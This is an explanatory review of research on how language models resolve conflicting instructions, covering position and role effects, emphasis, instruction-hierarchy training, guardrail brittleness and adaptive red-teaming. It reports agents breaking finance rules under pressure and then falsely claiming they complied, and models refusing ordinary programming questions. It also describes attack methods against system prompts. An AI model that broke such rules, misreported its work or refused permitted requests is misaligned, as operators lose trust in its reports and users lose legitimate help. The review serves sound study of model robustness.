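Position, emphasis and source all matter, as does what the instructions ask for, but how much each matters varies by model. When two conflicting instructions are in the same message, the models in the largest study usually follow the first. When they are in separate messages, some models mostly follow the later one, while others give more weight to the developer's. Wording an instruction more strongly makes some models more likely to follow it but has almost no effect on others.

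### Why a conflict is a sharper test

Suppose the furniture shop's system prompt limits replies to 80 words and a customer asks for at least 200. No reply can satisfy both, so the length of the model's reply shows which instruction it favoured. When rules are compatible, a model can follow all of them even if it favours some, so its replies may not show the preference.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much. Give each instruction a weight *w*, and suppose that a model follows it with odds of *w* to 1 when nothing opposes it. Weights of 20 and 8 then produce compliance rates of 95% and 89%, a gap of six points. If the two instructions conflict and the model chooses in proportion to their weights, the split is much wider:

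$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B} = \frac{20}{28} \approx 71\%$$

Conflicting instructions also test how the model interprets a contradiction, which a list of compatible rules doesn't. The model may treat the later instruction as a correction, which is often reasonable. A model that does this may still follow early rules when nothing contradicts them.

### Source and position usually move together

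Developers generally want an instruction's source, rather than its position, to settle a conflict. A ranking of sources for this purpose is called an instruction hierarchy. In the one Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, system messages outrank user messages, which outrank the output of tools (software the model can call). Under this ranking, the shop's 80-word limit overrides the customer's request.

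The system prompt nearly always comes first, however, so a model could obey it because it comes from the developer or because of a primacy effect. A model that ignores it could be giving the developer little weight or showing a recency effect. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, point out that an instruction's source simultaneously determines its position, the chat role that carries it and the label that names it.

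To separate them, they used 1,080 scenarios, most with five instructions that no reply could satisfy together. In one scenario, the model has to write structured data about accounts, and five sources each require a different format for the field names:

| Source | How it reaches the model | Required format | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator policy | System message | camelCase | `deliveryDate` |
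| Project configuration | Same system message, separate label | PascalCase | `DeliveryDate` |
| User | User message | kebab-case | `delivery-date` |
| Tool result | Reply to a tool call | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE | `DELIVERY_DATE` |
| Saved note | User message, labelled as a note | snake_case | `delivery_date` |

A program checks the format of the reply to identify which source's instruction the model followed. In this trial, Qwen3-8B followed the tool result. Other scenarios concern which tool to call first, where to save a file, the order of three steps, and whether to refuse an action. Each source gave each option about equally often, so a tendency to use camelCase couldn't make one source look stronger.

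To test position, the researchers sent the same two lines in both orders, in one message or in two. To test role, they sent the operator's line either as a real system message or as a user message with the same label, "Operator policy for this deployment." They tested 14 open models from three families, most of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations and about 1.9 million replies. The percentages below cover only replies that clearly followed one of the competing sources.

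### What won in each model family

When two conflicting instructions appeared in one message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the configuration. When the same instructions came in separate messages, that share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points, so the boundary between messages matters as much as the order.

The table shows how often the earlier line won in three situations. The Qwen models ran without reasoning, while gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model family, always reasons. The middle column is calculated from the published win rates of the later line.

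| Model | Both lines in one message | Ordinary line in an earlier message | Operator's line in the system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 16.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.6% | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.2% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 90.1% | 33.0% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.3% | 42.1% | 62.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.1% | 48.6% | 75.7% |

The difference between the last two columns roughly estimates how much the operator's authority adds to an early position. Authority adds over 20 points in gpt-oss and almost nothing in these Qwen 3.5 models, while in the Qwen 3 models the operator's line does worse than an ordinary early line. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system, developer and user messages in that order, which may explain its results. But the families also differ in chat format, and gpt-oss has only two models. The gpt-oss models also often took no action.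 Counting those replies against the operator lowers its share to 51% for gpt-oss-120b and 35% for gpt-oss-20b.

Laddha and colleagues compared giving the operator's instruction as a real system message with giving it as labelled user text. In tasks that involved calling a tool or saving a file, the instruction won less often as a system message in all 26 configurations, by up to 49 points. However, the chat templates put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message beside the operator's instruction, while the labelled version came after them. None of the configurations showed the drop in scenarios without such tools, such as the naming-format ones. Laddha and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the role or the nearby tool descriptions caused it.

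The effect of source is clearer when the operator's line comes last. The gpt-oss models followed that line about 88% of the time when it was sent as a real developer message, compared with 54% to 63% when it was sent as user text with the same label. The wording and order were the same in both cases, so the chat role probably made the difference.

Some of the recency effect may come from where the task appears in the conversation, since an instruction that comes after the task may look like a correction. In the Qwen 3 models, the later line's advantage was 17 to 29 points smaller when both lines came before the task than when at least one came after it.

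The researchers also used conflicts between two instructions to predict which instruction a model would follow when three or five conflicted. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0% is a uniform guess and 100% is a forecast based on the observed outcomes for each combination of sources and order. Predictions based on position alone scored 50% to 62% for Qwen 3 but only 1% to 27% for gpt-oss. Adding a fixed strength for each source improved the predictions for both gpt-oss models and 10 of the 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but for only 3 of the 10 Qwen 3 configurations.

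The preference for the first line within a message conflicts with OpenAI's specification, which favours the later instruction, as GPT-4.1 tends to do. Even OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the first line, whether the two lines were in the user message or the developer message. If a shop using such a model adds "Reply in at most 60 words" below an old limit of 80, the model may still follow the old limit, so deleting the old limit is safer than relying on order.

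Most of these instructions were single, artificial lines. When the researchers embedded them in realistic text, such as a 200-word operator prompt, the operator's share in gpt-oss fell by 15 to 30 points. Short test prompts may therefore overstate how much an instruction's source matters in a real deployment.

### Stating the priority more strongly

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested stronger wording directly. They took 100 writing tasks and six pairs of contradictory rules, such as writing in English or French, using at least 300 words or fewer than 50, and using all capitals or all lowercase. One rule went in the system message, and the other followed the task in the user's message. Testing each pair in both arrangements gave 1,200 prompts, and they also made a longer, more natural version of each.

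They measured how often a reply followed only the system's rule, only the user's rule, or neither. In the emphasised version, the system message also said "You must always follow this constraint". These are the percentages of replies that followed the system's rule:

| Model | Short prompts, plain | Short prompts, emphasised | Long prompts, plain | Long prompts, emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
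| Qwen 7B | 10.1 | 11.8 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Llama 8B | 6.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 18.2 |
| Llama 70B | 14.2 | 31.7 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3 | 32.6 | 41.0 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7 | 49.4 | 41.8 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 63.8 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

The extra sentence raised compliance in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 17.5 points, though the smallest changes could be due to chance. Even so, GPT-4o followed the system's rule in only 64% of short prompts, compared with 91% when it was given one rule and no conflicting one. The sentence also states a priority, so it does more than capitals or bold type, which only add emphasis.

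Geng and colleagues conclude that separating system and user messages fails to establish a reliable hierarchy. Their results support this but don't show why, because the system's rule always came first and the user's rule always followed the task. The Qwen and Llama models might have followed whichever rule came last.

Newer models score higher than those in *Control Illusion*, though on different tests. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) evaluated 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, models followed the system's requirement over the user's in 84.6% of cases, and the user's requirement over an instruction hidden in a tool's output in 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. But many of these tests involve prohibitions, such as never using a certain word or never revealing certain data, so the improvement may not come entirely from newer models.

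McCauley and colleagues also tried stricter wording, including orders to ignore attempts to override the system prompt and warnings not to trust tool output. This improved compliance for only some models. When the conflicting instruction came from a tool, the benefit also depended on how the tool delivered it.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. A system prompt that claimed "absolute priority over any user input" raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance with system instructions by 27 points but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Strong wording may mainly help models that already treat the system message as authoritative.

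Numbered priorities seem to work better when a model reasons. Laddha and colleagues tagged two conflicting instructions with numbers and told the model to follow the one with the lower number. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, Qwen3.5-122B followed the correct one 76% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it. But none of the 26 configurations reached 95% when the total also included usable replies that followed neither instruction.

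### Preferences for the content itself

A model may also choose an instruction because of what it asks for. To measure this, Geng and colleagues put both rules in the user's message, gave neither priority, and averaged over both orders. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of replies that follow only the first or only the second type of rule, the content bias is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{R_1 + R_2}$$

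Many of the measured biases were larger than 0.5, which means that the model chose one rule more than three times as often as the other. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, texts of at least ten sentences to texts of fewer than five, and avoiding given keywords to including them. They disagreed on word count, where Qwen 7B strongly favoured the short limit and Llama 8B the long one.

Some of these preferences may just be default behaviour. A model that ignored both rules about keywords would usually leave out "awesome" and so appear to obey the ban. A typical blog post also has more than ten sentences. Default behaviour doesn't explain the preference for lowercase, because ordinary text breaks that rule too.

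Geng and colleagues then attributed the rules to people of different standing, such as a CEO and an intern, within a single user message. They report that these social cues had more influence than system and user roles:

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | Journal over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
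| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

These figures leave out replies that followed neither rule. The social tests used both orders and swapped which rule each person gave, so a model that ignored status would score 50%. By that standard, the CEO had little influence on Qwen 7B, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern more often than the CEO. Qwen 7B followed the system message over the user's in only 14.4% of the counted replies, which is much further from 50%. The user's message influenced Qwen 7B more than any of the social cues did, though this may be because of its position and closeness to the task. The claim about social cues is better supported for GPT-4o mini.

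Models rarely tell the user about a conflict. *Control Illusion* found that the share of replies mentioning one ranged from 0.1% for Qwen 7B to 20.3% for Llama 70B. When GPT-4o mentioned the conflict, it almost never followed only the user's rule, but it followed neither rule about half the time. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases typical of a mention or a hedge and found them in at most 2.9% of replies. A developer who relies on the model to report contradictions in a prompt will miss most of them.

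### What happens inside the model

Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared eight models on 41 conflicts about language, format and style. They measured how often replies followed the first instruction when both instructions were in one user message, and how often they followed it when it was the system message and the other instruction came from the user. A higher share in the second case suggests that the system message carries authority.

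The difference ranged from +45 points for Gemma 4 31B to −29 for Llama 3.1 8B, with gpt-oss-20b at +20. It was only +2 for Gemma 3 27B. A sound measure should show little difference for that model, because its chat template has no system role and puts the system text in the user's turn.

The researchers call the models with clearly negative scores "anti-hierarchy", but the label may be unfair because their comparison both changes the role and splits one message into two. In experiments by Laddha and colleagues, the first line lost at least 20 points from splitting alone, even without a system message. If Llama behaves similarly, its negative score may reflect a tendency to follow later messages rather than disregard for the system message.

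They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe used the vector at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the reply would follow the system or the user. The best probe was right 97% of the time on balanced data, where guessing would score 50%. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 95% and 93%.

Part of this success is possible without access to the model's internals. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the wording of each side, and which way round the instructions were scored 80%. The researchers treat the remaining 17 points as information beyond these surface features. But the classifier added up each feature's separate effect, so it couldn't capture a preference for English, whoever asks for it, which depends on the combination of conflict and direction. Content preferences like this could account for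 some of the 17 points.

The probe also predicts which instruction Llama will follow, not which it should follow, so its success doesn't show that Llama represents the system message's authority but doesn't act on it. In Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes trained on one category of conflict were right only about half the time on others, so they didn't find one general signal.

To check whether such a signal affects behaviour, the researchers added a probe's direction to Llama's internal vectors while it wrote. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance with system instructions only from 13% to 16%. Averaging the directions from four probes, each for a different conflict, raised it to 53%. How well a direction predicts the outcome is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes the reply.

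The 53% excludes incoherent replies, and one of the automatic checks counted future tense as present tense. In the conflict between JSON, a data format, and plain English, steering produced plain English in 85% of replies when the system asked for it, but almost never produced JSON when the system asked for that. Steering may have pushed Llama towards prose rather than towards following the system's instruction. The tense conflict was similarly one-sided, but the other two conflicts improved in both directions, which is better evidence that steering affects whose instruction Llama follows.

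### The same rule in a document or from the user

Rules at work often conflict with a task rather than with another rule. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 97 office tasks that they could complete fully only by breaking a rule. In one example, a user asks for a payment that needs two signatures but has only one. The two-signature rule appeared either in a company document that the task referred to or in the user's instruction. Neither version gave the user authority to waive it.

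Each of 12 open models attempted every task with and without pressure to persist. The pressure consisted of instructions to finish the job and up to six automatic reminders if the agent stopped early. These are the average percentages of runs that broke the rule:

| | Rule in a document | Rule stated by the user |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 32.2% | 4.7% |
| Pressure to finish | 43.6% | 8.5% |

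The averages combine two very different groups of models. Without pressure, six models broke rules placed in a document in 50% to 66% of runs, while the other six did so in at most 6.2%. Gemma 4 31B broke the rule in 1.5% of runs when the user stated it and in 66.0% when it was in a document. GLM 5.3 almost never broke a rule in either version.

Agents under pressure had almost always seen the document rules they broke. In 98.3% of these violations, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. A model acting as judge reviewed a sample of 98 and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

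A simple recency effect can't explain this gap either, because the agents read the document after the user's instruction. Source is a better explanation, but the two versions also differ in difficulty. The user's version specifies which items the rule covers, whereas an agent with the document has to work that out by combining the rule with information from the work tools.

Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to a preference for rules given in the user's instruction. That preference may reflect a problem with the hierarchy itself, although the study doesn't test this. If user messages outrank everything that arrives through tools, an agent may put the request to pay above the finance procedure, even though the user can't waive that procedure. Gpt-oss-120b, which gave the developer's line so much weight in the naming-format study, broke document rules in 89.7% of runs under pressure, more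 than any other model. One model isn't enough to establish the link, but ranking instructions by source may sometimes lead to the wrong result.

Pressure to finish, which resembles emphasis on the task, led agents to break the rule more often. Half of the added violations occurred before the first reminder, when the agent had seen only the opening instructions. The agents' reports did not reliably reveal violations. In about a third of the 178 violations that the judge examined, the agent ended by falsely claiming that it had complied.

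### Position bias, respect for a source, or taste

The best evidence of a true position bias is the first line's advantage within one message, because the experiment swapped the order and balanced sources and content. The advantage held in all 26 configurations. Between messages, position still matters most in Qwen 3, while gpt-oss and Gemma 4 31B have learned to favor the developer's message. Most conflict tests can't separate position from source because they always put the system prompt first. Content preferences can be as strong as either effect, so a test that uses only one pair of rules, in one direction, may measure only those preferences.

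The shop could separate these influences by testing its own word limits. It would put "at most 80 words" and "at least 200 words" in both orders, and swap which one comes from the developer and which from the customer. If the model follows the short limit in every version, it is biased toward short replies. If its choice changes with the order, position matters, and if it follows whichever limit the developer gives, source matters. If the chat template accepts a system message only at the start, the shop would have to send the developer's line as labelled user text when that line comes second.

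Position may matter little in the shop's ordinary prompt even if such a test shows a strong position preference. Elder and colleagues found no regular effect of position in lists of ten compatible rules, and McMillan detected none in a long configuration file. So removing contradictory rules may help the shop more than finding the best order for them.

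## Do ordering and emphasis hold up under adversarial testing?

Ordering and emphasis probably don't hold up on their own, although none of the studies below directly tests shuffled or emphasised rules against attacks. Even harmless additions to a prompt change many guardrail verdicts, and detailed system prompts reduce failures but don't eliminate them. Training a model to rank the sources of its instructions has worked better against persistent attackers, but paid testers still got the trained model to break its rules in about 12% of tasks.

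A measure can pass an easy test and fail a harder one. Three levels of test differ mainly in who chooses the input:

| Test | Who chooses the input | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless change | A tester who isn't looking for failures | How stable the model is in ordinary use |
| Automated search | A program that keeps moving towards inputs that cause failures | Whether failures exist and how easily a search finds them |
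| Adaptive attacker | Someone who knows the defence and adjusts to it | How long the defence resists |

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant wrongly promises a delivery date in response to one ordinary message in 1,000. A tester who tries 300 ordinary messages has a 74% chance of seeing no failure. An attacker needs only one message that works, and can use a search program to try many more messages and concentrate on the kinds that come close to causing the failure.

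### Harmless additions

A guardrail model's verdict on a request shouldn't depend on harmless text beside it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds retrieved documents to the prompt. The researchers gave five models 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages retrieved for each request. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong.

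Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. It changed about 24% of its verdicts, and 90% of those changes were for the worse, so it missed roughly 19 more harmful requests in every hundred. When the five models judged replies instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers checked 150 of those changes by hand, and 64% were for the worse.

A single passage caused most of the instability. When gpt-oss-20b judged replies, adding one passage changed 12.4% of its verdicts, and adding eight changed 15.5%. The one-passage test used passages matched to the request, although the paper's conclusion calls the single passage irrelevant. The test with irrelevant passages used five random ones at a time. These also changed verdicts, though usually somewhat less often.

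The harmless text seems to push verdicts towards "safe". On 1,569 safe requests, the models changed about 14% of their verdicts, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. If the shop's guardrail model reads the delivery policy along with each reply, it might therefore approve more replies, including some that promise a date.

She and colleagues then told the models to ignore the documents. Verdicts on replies became slightly more stable in all five models, and verdicts on requests in three. But among the verdicts on requests that still changed, the share that changed for the worse rose in four models. Xu and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore the order of a list had similarly little effect. More reasoning lowered gpt-oss-120b's rate of changed verdicts by only 0.5 points for requests and 1.5 for replies.

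Shuffling the rules, another harmless change, altered between 11% and 34% of guardrail verdicts on GuardSet-X. Neither result came from inputs designed to cause a failure.

### Automated search

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built a program called SURF that searches for a chosen kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. It starts from a large collection of short descriptions, such as "the query is in Russian". One model writes a prompt that fits up to five of them, the tested model answers, and a judge scores the failure from 0 to 100. SURF then gives each description *a* a weight based on the highest-scoring prompts so far:

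$$w(a) = \sum_{j \,:\, a \in A_j} s_j$$

Here $A_j$ is the set of descriptions behind prompt *j*, and $s_j$ is that prompt's score. Descriptions with high weights are more likely to appear in the next round. A typical search tests 360 prompts per round for up to 20 rounds. The researchers usually ran 15 searches in parallel, for a total of up to 108,000 prompts.

The failures were often strange. Claude Haiku 4.5 told a user that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming question that mentioned invoices and vouchers. The search for unjustified refusals produced 75 prompts for each model. All 75 caused unjustified refusals in Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only one did in Claude Opus 4.5. These are the worst prompts the search could find, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. Reworded versions of the prompts generally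 still caused failures in tens of per cent of replies, which suggests the failures didn't depend on exact wording.

The main searches used no system prompt. When Murray and colleagues repeated them with Anthropic's published system prompts for its Claude models, failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce, but they conclude that the prompts "do not solve these issues". SURF searched again with each system prompt in place, which is a harder test than replaying the old failures.

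The instructions may account for little of the improvement. The researchers had found that Tülu 3, an open model, sometimes denied true statements about who invented what. It did this less often when the conversation already included correct answers, but even examples of the error reduced the failure rate compared with no examples. Almost any preceding text might help by making the prompt less like the short questions from which the model learned the habit. This is another reason to compare "IMPORTANT" with neutral text.

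### Prompting, decoding and training compared

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on user messages that contradict the rules and on messages that don't. The researchers took 14 system prompts from assistants that people had shared online, edited them, and wrote 239 user messages. Another 504 tests filled the conversation with examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to distract the model from its instructions. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the researchers on 94% of a sample.

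They added three existing tests. S-RuLES includes messages designed to make a model break simple rules, and TensorTrust uses attacks that players of an online game had tried on each other. S-IFEval puts rules such as word limits in the system prompt, with no conflict. These are the percentages of tests that Llama 3.1 8B passed with each method:

| Method | Written messages | Distraction | S-RuLES | TensorTrust | S-IFEval |
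|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 61.9 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 66.2 |
| Double-checking | 51.5 | 69.8 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 70.4 |
| Guided decoding | 57.7 | 78.8 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 77.2 |
| Training on examples | 50.6 | 29.2 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| Training on preferences | 72.0 | 83.3 | 58.0 | 46.9 | 77.0 |
| Both kinds of training | 66.9 | 81.0 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 83.8 |

Double-checking uses only prompting: the model is shown its first reply and asked to edit it to follow the system prompt better. This raised scores by four to eight points on three tests and lowered them by about four points on the two tests with attacks, although the drop on TensorTrust could be due to chance.

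Guided decoding, or classifier-free guidance, changes how the model chooses each token *x*. It compares the token's probability with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{without}}(x) \left(\frac{p_{\text{with}}(x)}{p_{\text{without}}(x)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

With γ = 1, guided decoding leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose the shop's rules lower the probability of "Friday" from 10% to 5%. With γ = 2, its weight falls further, to 0.10 × 0.5² = 2.5%, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Guided decoding raised all five scores, but the researchers report the best setting for each test, which makes the method look more effective.

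Training on examples teaches the model to imitate good replies, while training on preferences shows it a better and a worse reply to the same message. Used alone, each method made the model much worse on at least one test. Training on examples cut the distraction score by more than half, and training on preferences lowered the TensorTrust score by almost nine points. Only the combination made large gains on every test, so a developer who ran a single test could easily have chosen the wrong method.

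Mu and colleagues also tried increasing the model's attention to the system message, the closest their study comes to testing emphasis, and saw little improvement. Even without any conflict or attack, the success rate of all five models tested approached zero when the researchers added up to 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game.

Newer models do better on some of these tests. GPT-4o passed 65.3% of the written messages and 54.6% of the distraction tests, while OpenAI later measured 82% and 88% for GPT-5 mini. Stronger models may gain less from extra instructions. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), safety instructions in the system prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points but changed the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro by less than half a point. A separate guardrail raised every model's score more than the instructions did, with gains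 of 2.8 to 7.7 points.

### Training on the ranking itself

The main alternative to rearranging or emphasising rules is to train the model on the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in *IH-Challenge* (2026). Each training task puts a simple rule, such as including a given word or never revealing a code, in a higher-ranked message. A second model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5 mini break the rule, sees the result and revises the message, within a limited number of tries. A short program then checks GPT-5 mini's reply, and replies that follow the rule earn a reward.

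The rules are deliberately easy to follow, so a failure reflects the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task. The opposing model always trains against the latest version of GPT-5 mini, so its messages become harder to resist as training continues. Some tasks contain a harmless request that only looks forbidden, and refusing it counts as a failure. Otherwise, the model could earn rewards by refusing everything suspicious.

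| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 tests of conflict | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| TensorTrust, developer against user | 76% | 91% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden | 79% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 83% | 83% |
| Chats in which it beat OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

With a safety policy in the system prompt, the share of unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. But the model got worse at ordinary conversation, beating o1 less often and scoring lower on style. Guo and colleagues call these declines slight, but a developer whose customers mostly ask harmless questions might disagree.

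When the researchers left out the tasks with harmless requests, robustness rose a little further, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. The less helpful model would have ranked higher if the researchers had measured only robustness.

The same study comes closest to testing order against hostile messages. The researchers repeated the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked message, which puts a copy of it nearer the reply. In a separate test, they added a statement of the hierarchy to the system prompt. Repetition made the original GPT-5 mini more robust but slightly less capable. In the trained model, the added safeguards they tested improved robustness less and reduced capability more, and some reduced both. The messages in this comparison were fixed in advance, so it doesn't show how well repetition works against an attacker who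 adapts to it.

### People who adapt

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts, with a bonus for success:

| Model | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Tasks in which the tester succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 271 | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| Trained model | 265 | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| Trained model with monitor | 268 | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

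The testers made more attempts against the trained model and succeeded much less often. But their attacks used the kinds of task it was trained on, so the gain could be smaller for other rules.

The monitor is a second copy of the model that checks each reply for violations. Its additional benefit of 4.6 points could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The researchers also trained an automated attacker against the fixed model. The attacker's success rate kept climbing during training, but more slowly when the monitor was present. The monitor had seemed to add little to the trained model on fixed attacks, so a fixed test can underrate a defence as well as overrate it.

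*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks have bypassed published defences more generally. There is little reason to expect a defence made only of prompt text to do better.

### Refusing more or judging better

A stricter prompt can make a model look safer simply by making it refuse more. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones, and let *z* convert each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

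$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

A higher *d′* means the model's refusals better separate harmful from harmless requests. A lower *c* means it refuses more readily, whatever the request.

The researchers tested 13 models with eight types of system prompt, such as prompts that favour answering, refusing or asking for clarification. They wrote each type at three levels of detail. The most detailed version added a default for uncertain cases, for example to refuse when unsure. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages by reversing the formulas:

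| System prompt | *d′* | *c* | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.435 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit with default | 2.41 | 0.363 | 80% | 5.8% |

More detail made the models refuse more of both kinds of request, while the small differences in *d′* could be due to chance. The type of prompt likewise had a much larger effect on *c* than on *d′*. Prompts that favoured answering gave a slightly higher *d′* (2.46) than prompts that demanded evidence (2.25), but the choice of model affected *d′* far more.

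Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result is better supported for the ten open models. A small model also labeled each reply without seeing the request, and its final labels matched a human rater's on only 69% of a sample of replies from those three models.

The same two measures would suit the shop's test of capitals on the delivery-date ban, although that test varies emphasis rather than detail. If capitals lower *c* and leave *d′* unchanged, the assistant has become more cautious without getting better at recognising a promise.

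### Emphasis is open to everyone

Capitals and warning words are ordinary text, so anyone who can write in the prompt can use them too. In the earlier softmax illustration, emphasis raised a rule's attention score by 1. If the shop's rule and a customer's contrary request start with equal scores, that increase gives the rule

$$\frac{e}{e+1} \approx 73\%$$

of the attention the two share. If the customer also writes in capitals, the split returns to 50%. The benefit depends on the other side not doing the same.

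Some evidence suggests that emphasis can also work against a rule. In Unfinished-Bench, agents broke more rules when they were pressured to finish the task. Geng and colleagues strengthened only the system's rule, so their gains may be smaller when the user's message is equally forceful.

The argument is weaker for models that have learned whose emphasis counts, as the gpt-oss models' response to real developer messages suggests. Guo and colleagues also found that training made GPT-5 mini more resistant to messages that falsely claimed a higher rank. In such models, a developer's emphasis might keep some of its advantage, but the advantage would come from the source of the message rather than from capitals alone.

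### Ten attempts at one rule

Shuffling raises a different problem, because someone who wants to break a rule can try again. The earlier calculation for ten replies under the shop's invented slot rates also gives the chance that a rule fails at least once in ten independent attempts, $1 - q^{10}$, where *q* is the share of attempts in which the model follows it:

| Where the ban on delivery dates stands | Followed on each attempt | Fails at least once in ten |
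|---|---|---|
| Always first | 95% | 40% |
| Always fifth | 90% | 65% |
| Shuffled before every reply | 86% | 78% |
| Always second or fourth | 85% | 80% |
| Always third | 75% | 94% |

Shuffling nearly doubles the risk to a ban that would otherwise come first, so a rule that attackers are likely to target belongs in the best slot, if the developer knows which slot that is. Shuffling helps more when several rules are equally important and the attacker can choose the weakest. If breaking any one of the five rules is enough for the attack to succeed, and the slots affect all rules equally, shuffling makes no difference.

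Real attempts aren't independent. If they were, at 0.4% per attempt, at least one of 52 attempts would succeed about 19% of the time, but the testers beat the trained GPT-5 mini in only 11.7% of tasks. They probably succeeded quickly on some tasks and failed on every attempt at others.

Shuffling can also let a customer break a rule by resending the same message. Suppose a message makes the model break the ban only when the ban is third in the list, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the ban is fixed in first place, the message never works, however often the customer sends it. With shuffling, the ban is third in one call out of five on average, so the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%.

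Random order helps the shop by making an attacker's feedback less reliable. When a reworded message succeeds, the attacker can't tell whether the new wording or the order of the rules was responsible. This might slow the attacker down, but they can send each version several times and compare success rates.

The gains from reordering rules are small compared with what is needed to withstand repeated attempts. To keep the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts below 5%, the model must follow the rule at least 99.5% of the time on each attempt. Even the best position in the example reaches only 95%.

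A direct test would compare four versions of one prompt, with the rules in fixed or shuffled order and with or without emphasis. Attackers would know which version they faced and get the same number of attempts against each. They would also have to develop new attacks for each version, because reusing attacks developed against the plain, fixed-order version would make any change to the prompt look like a defence.
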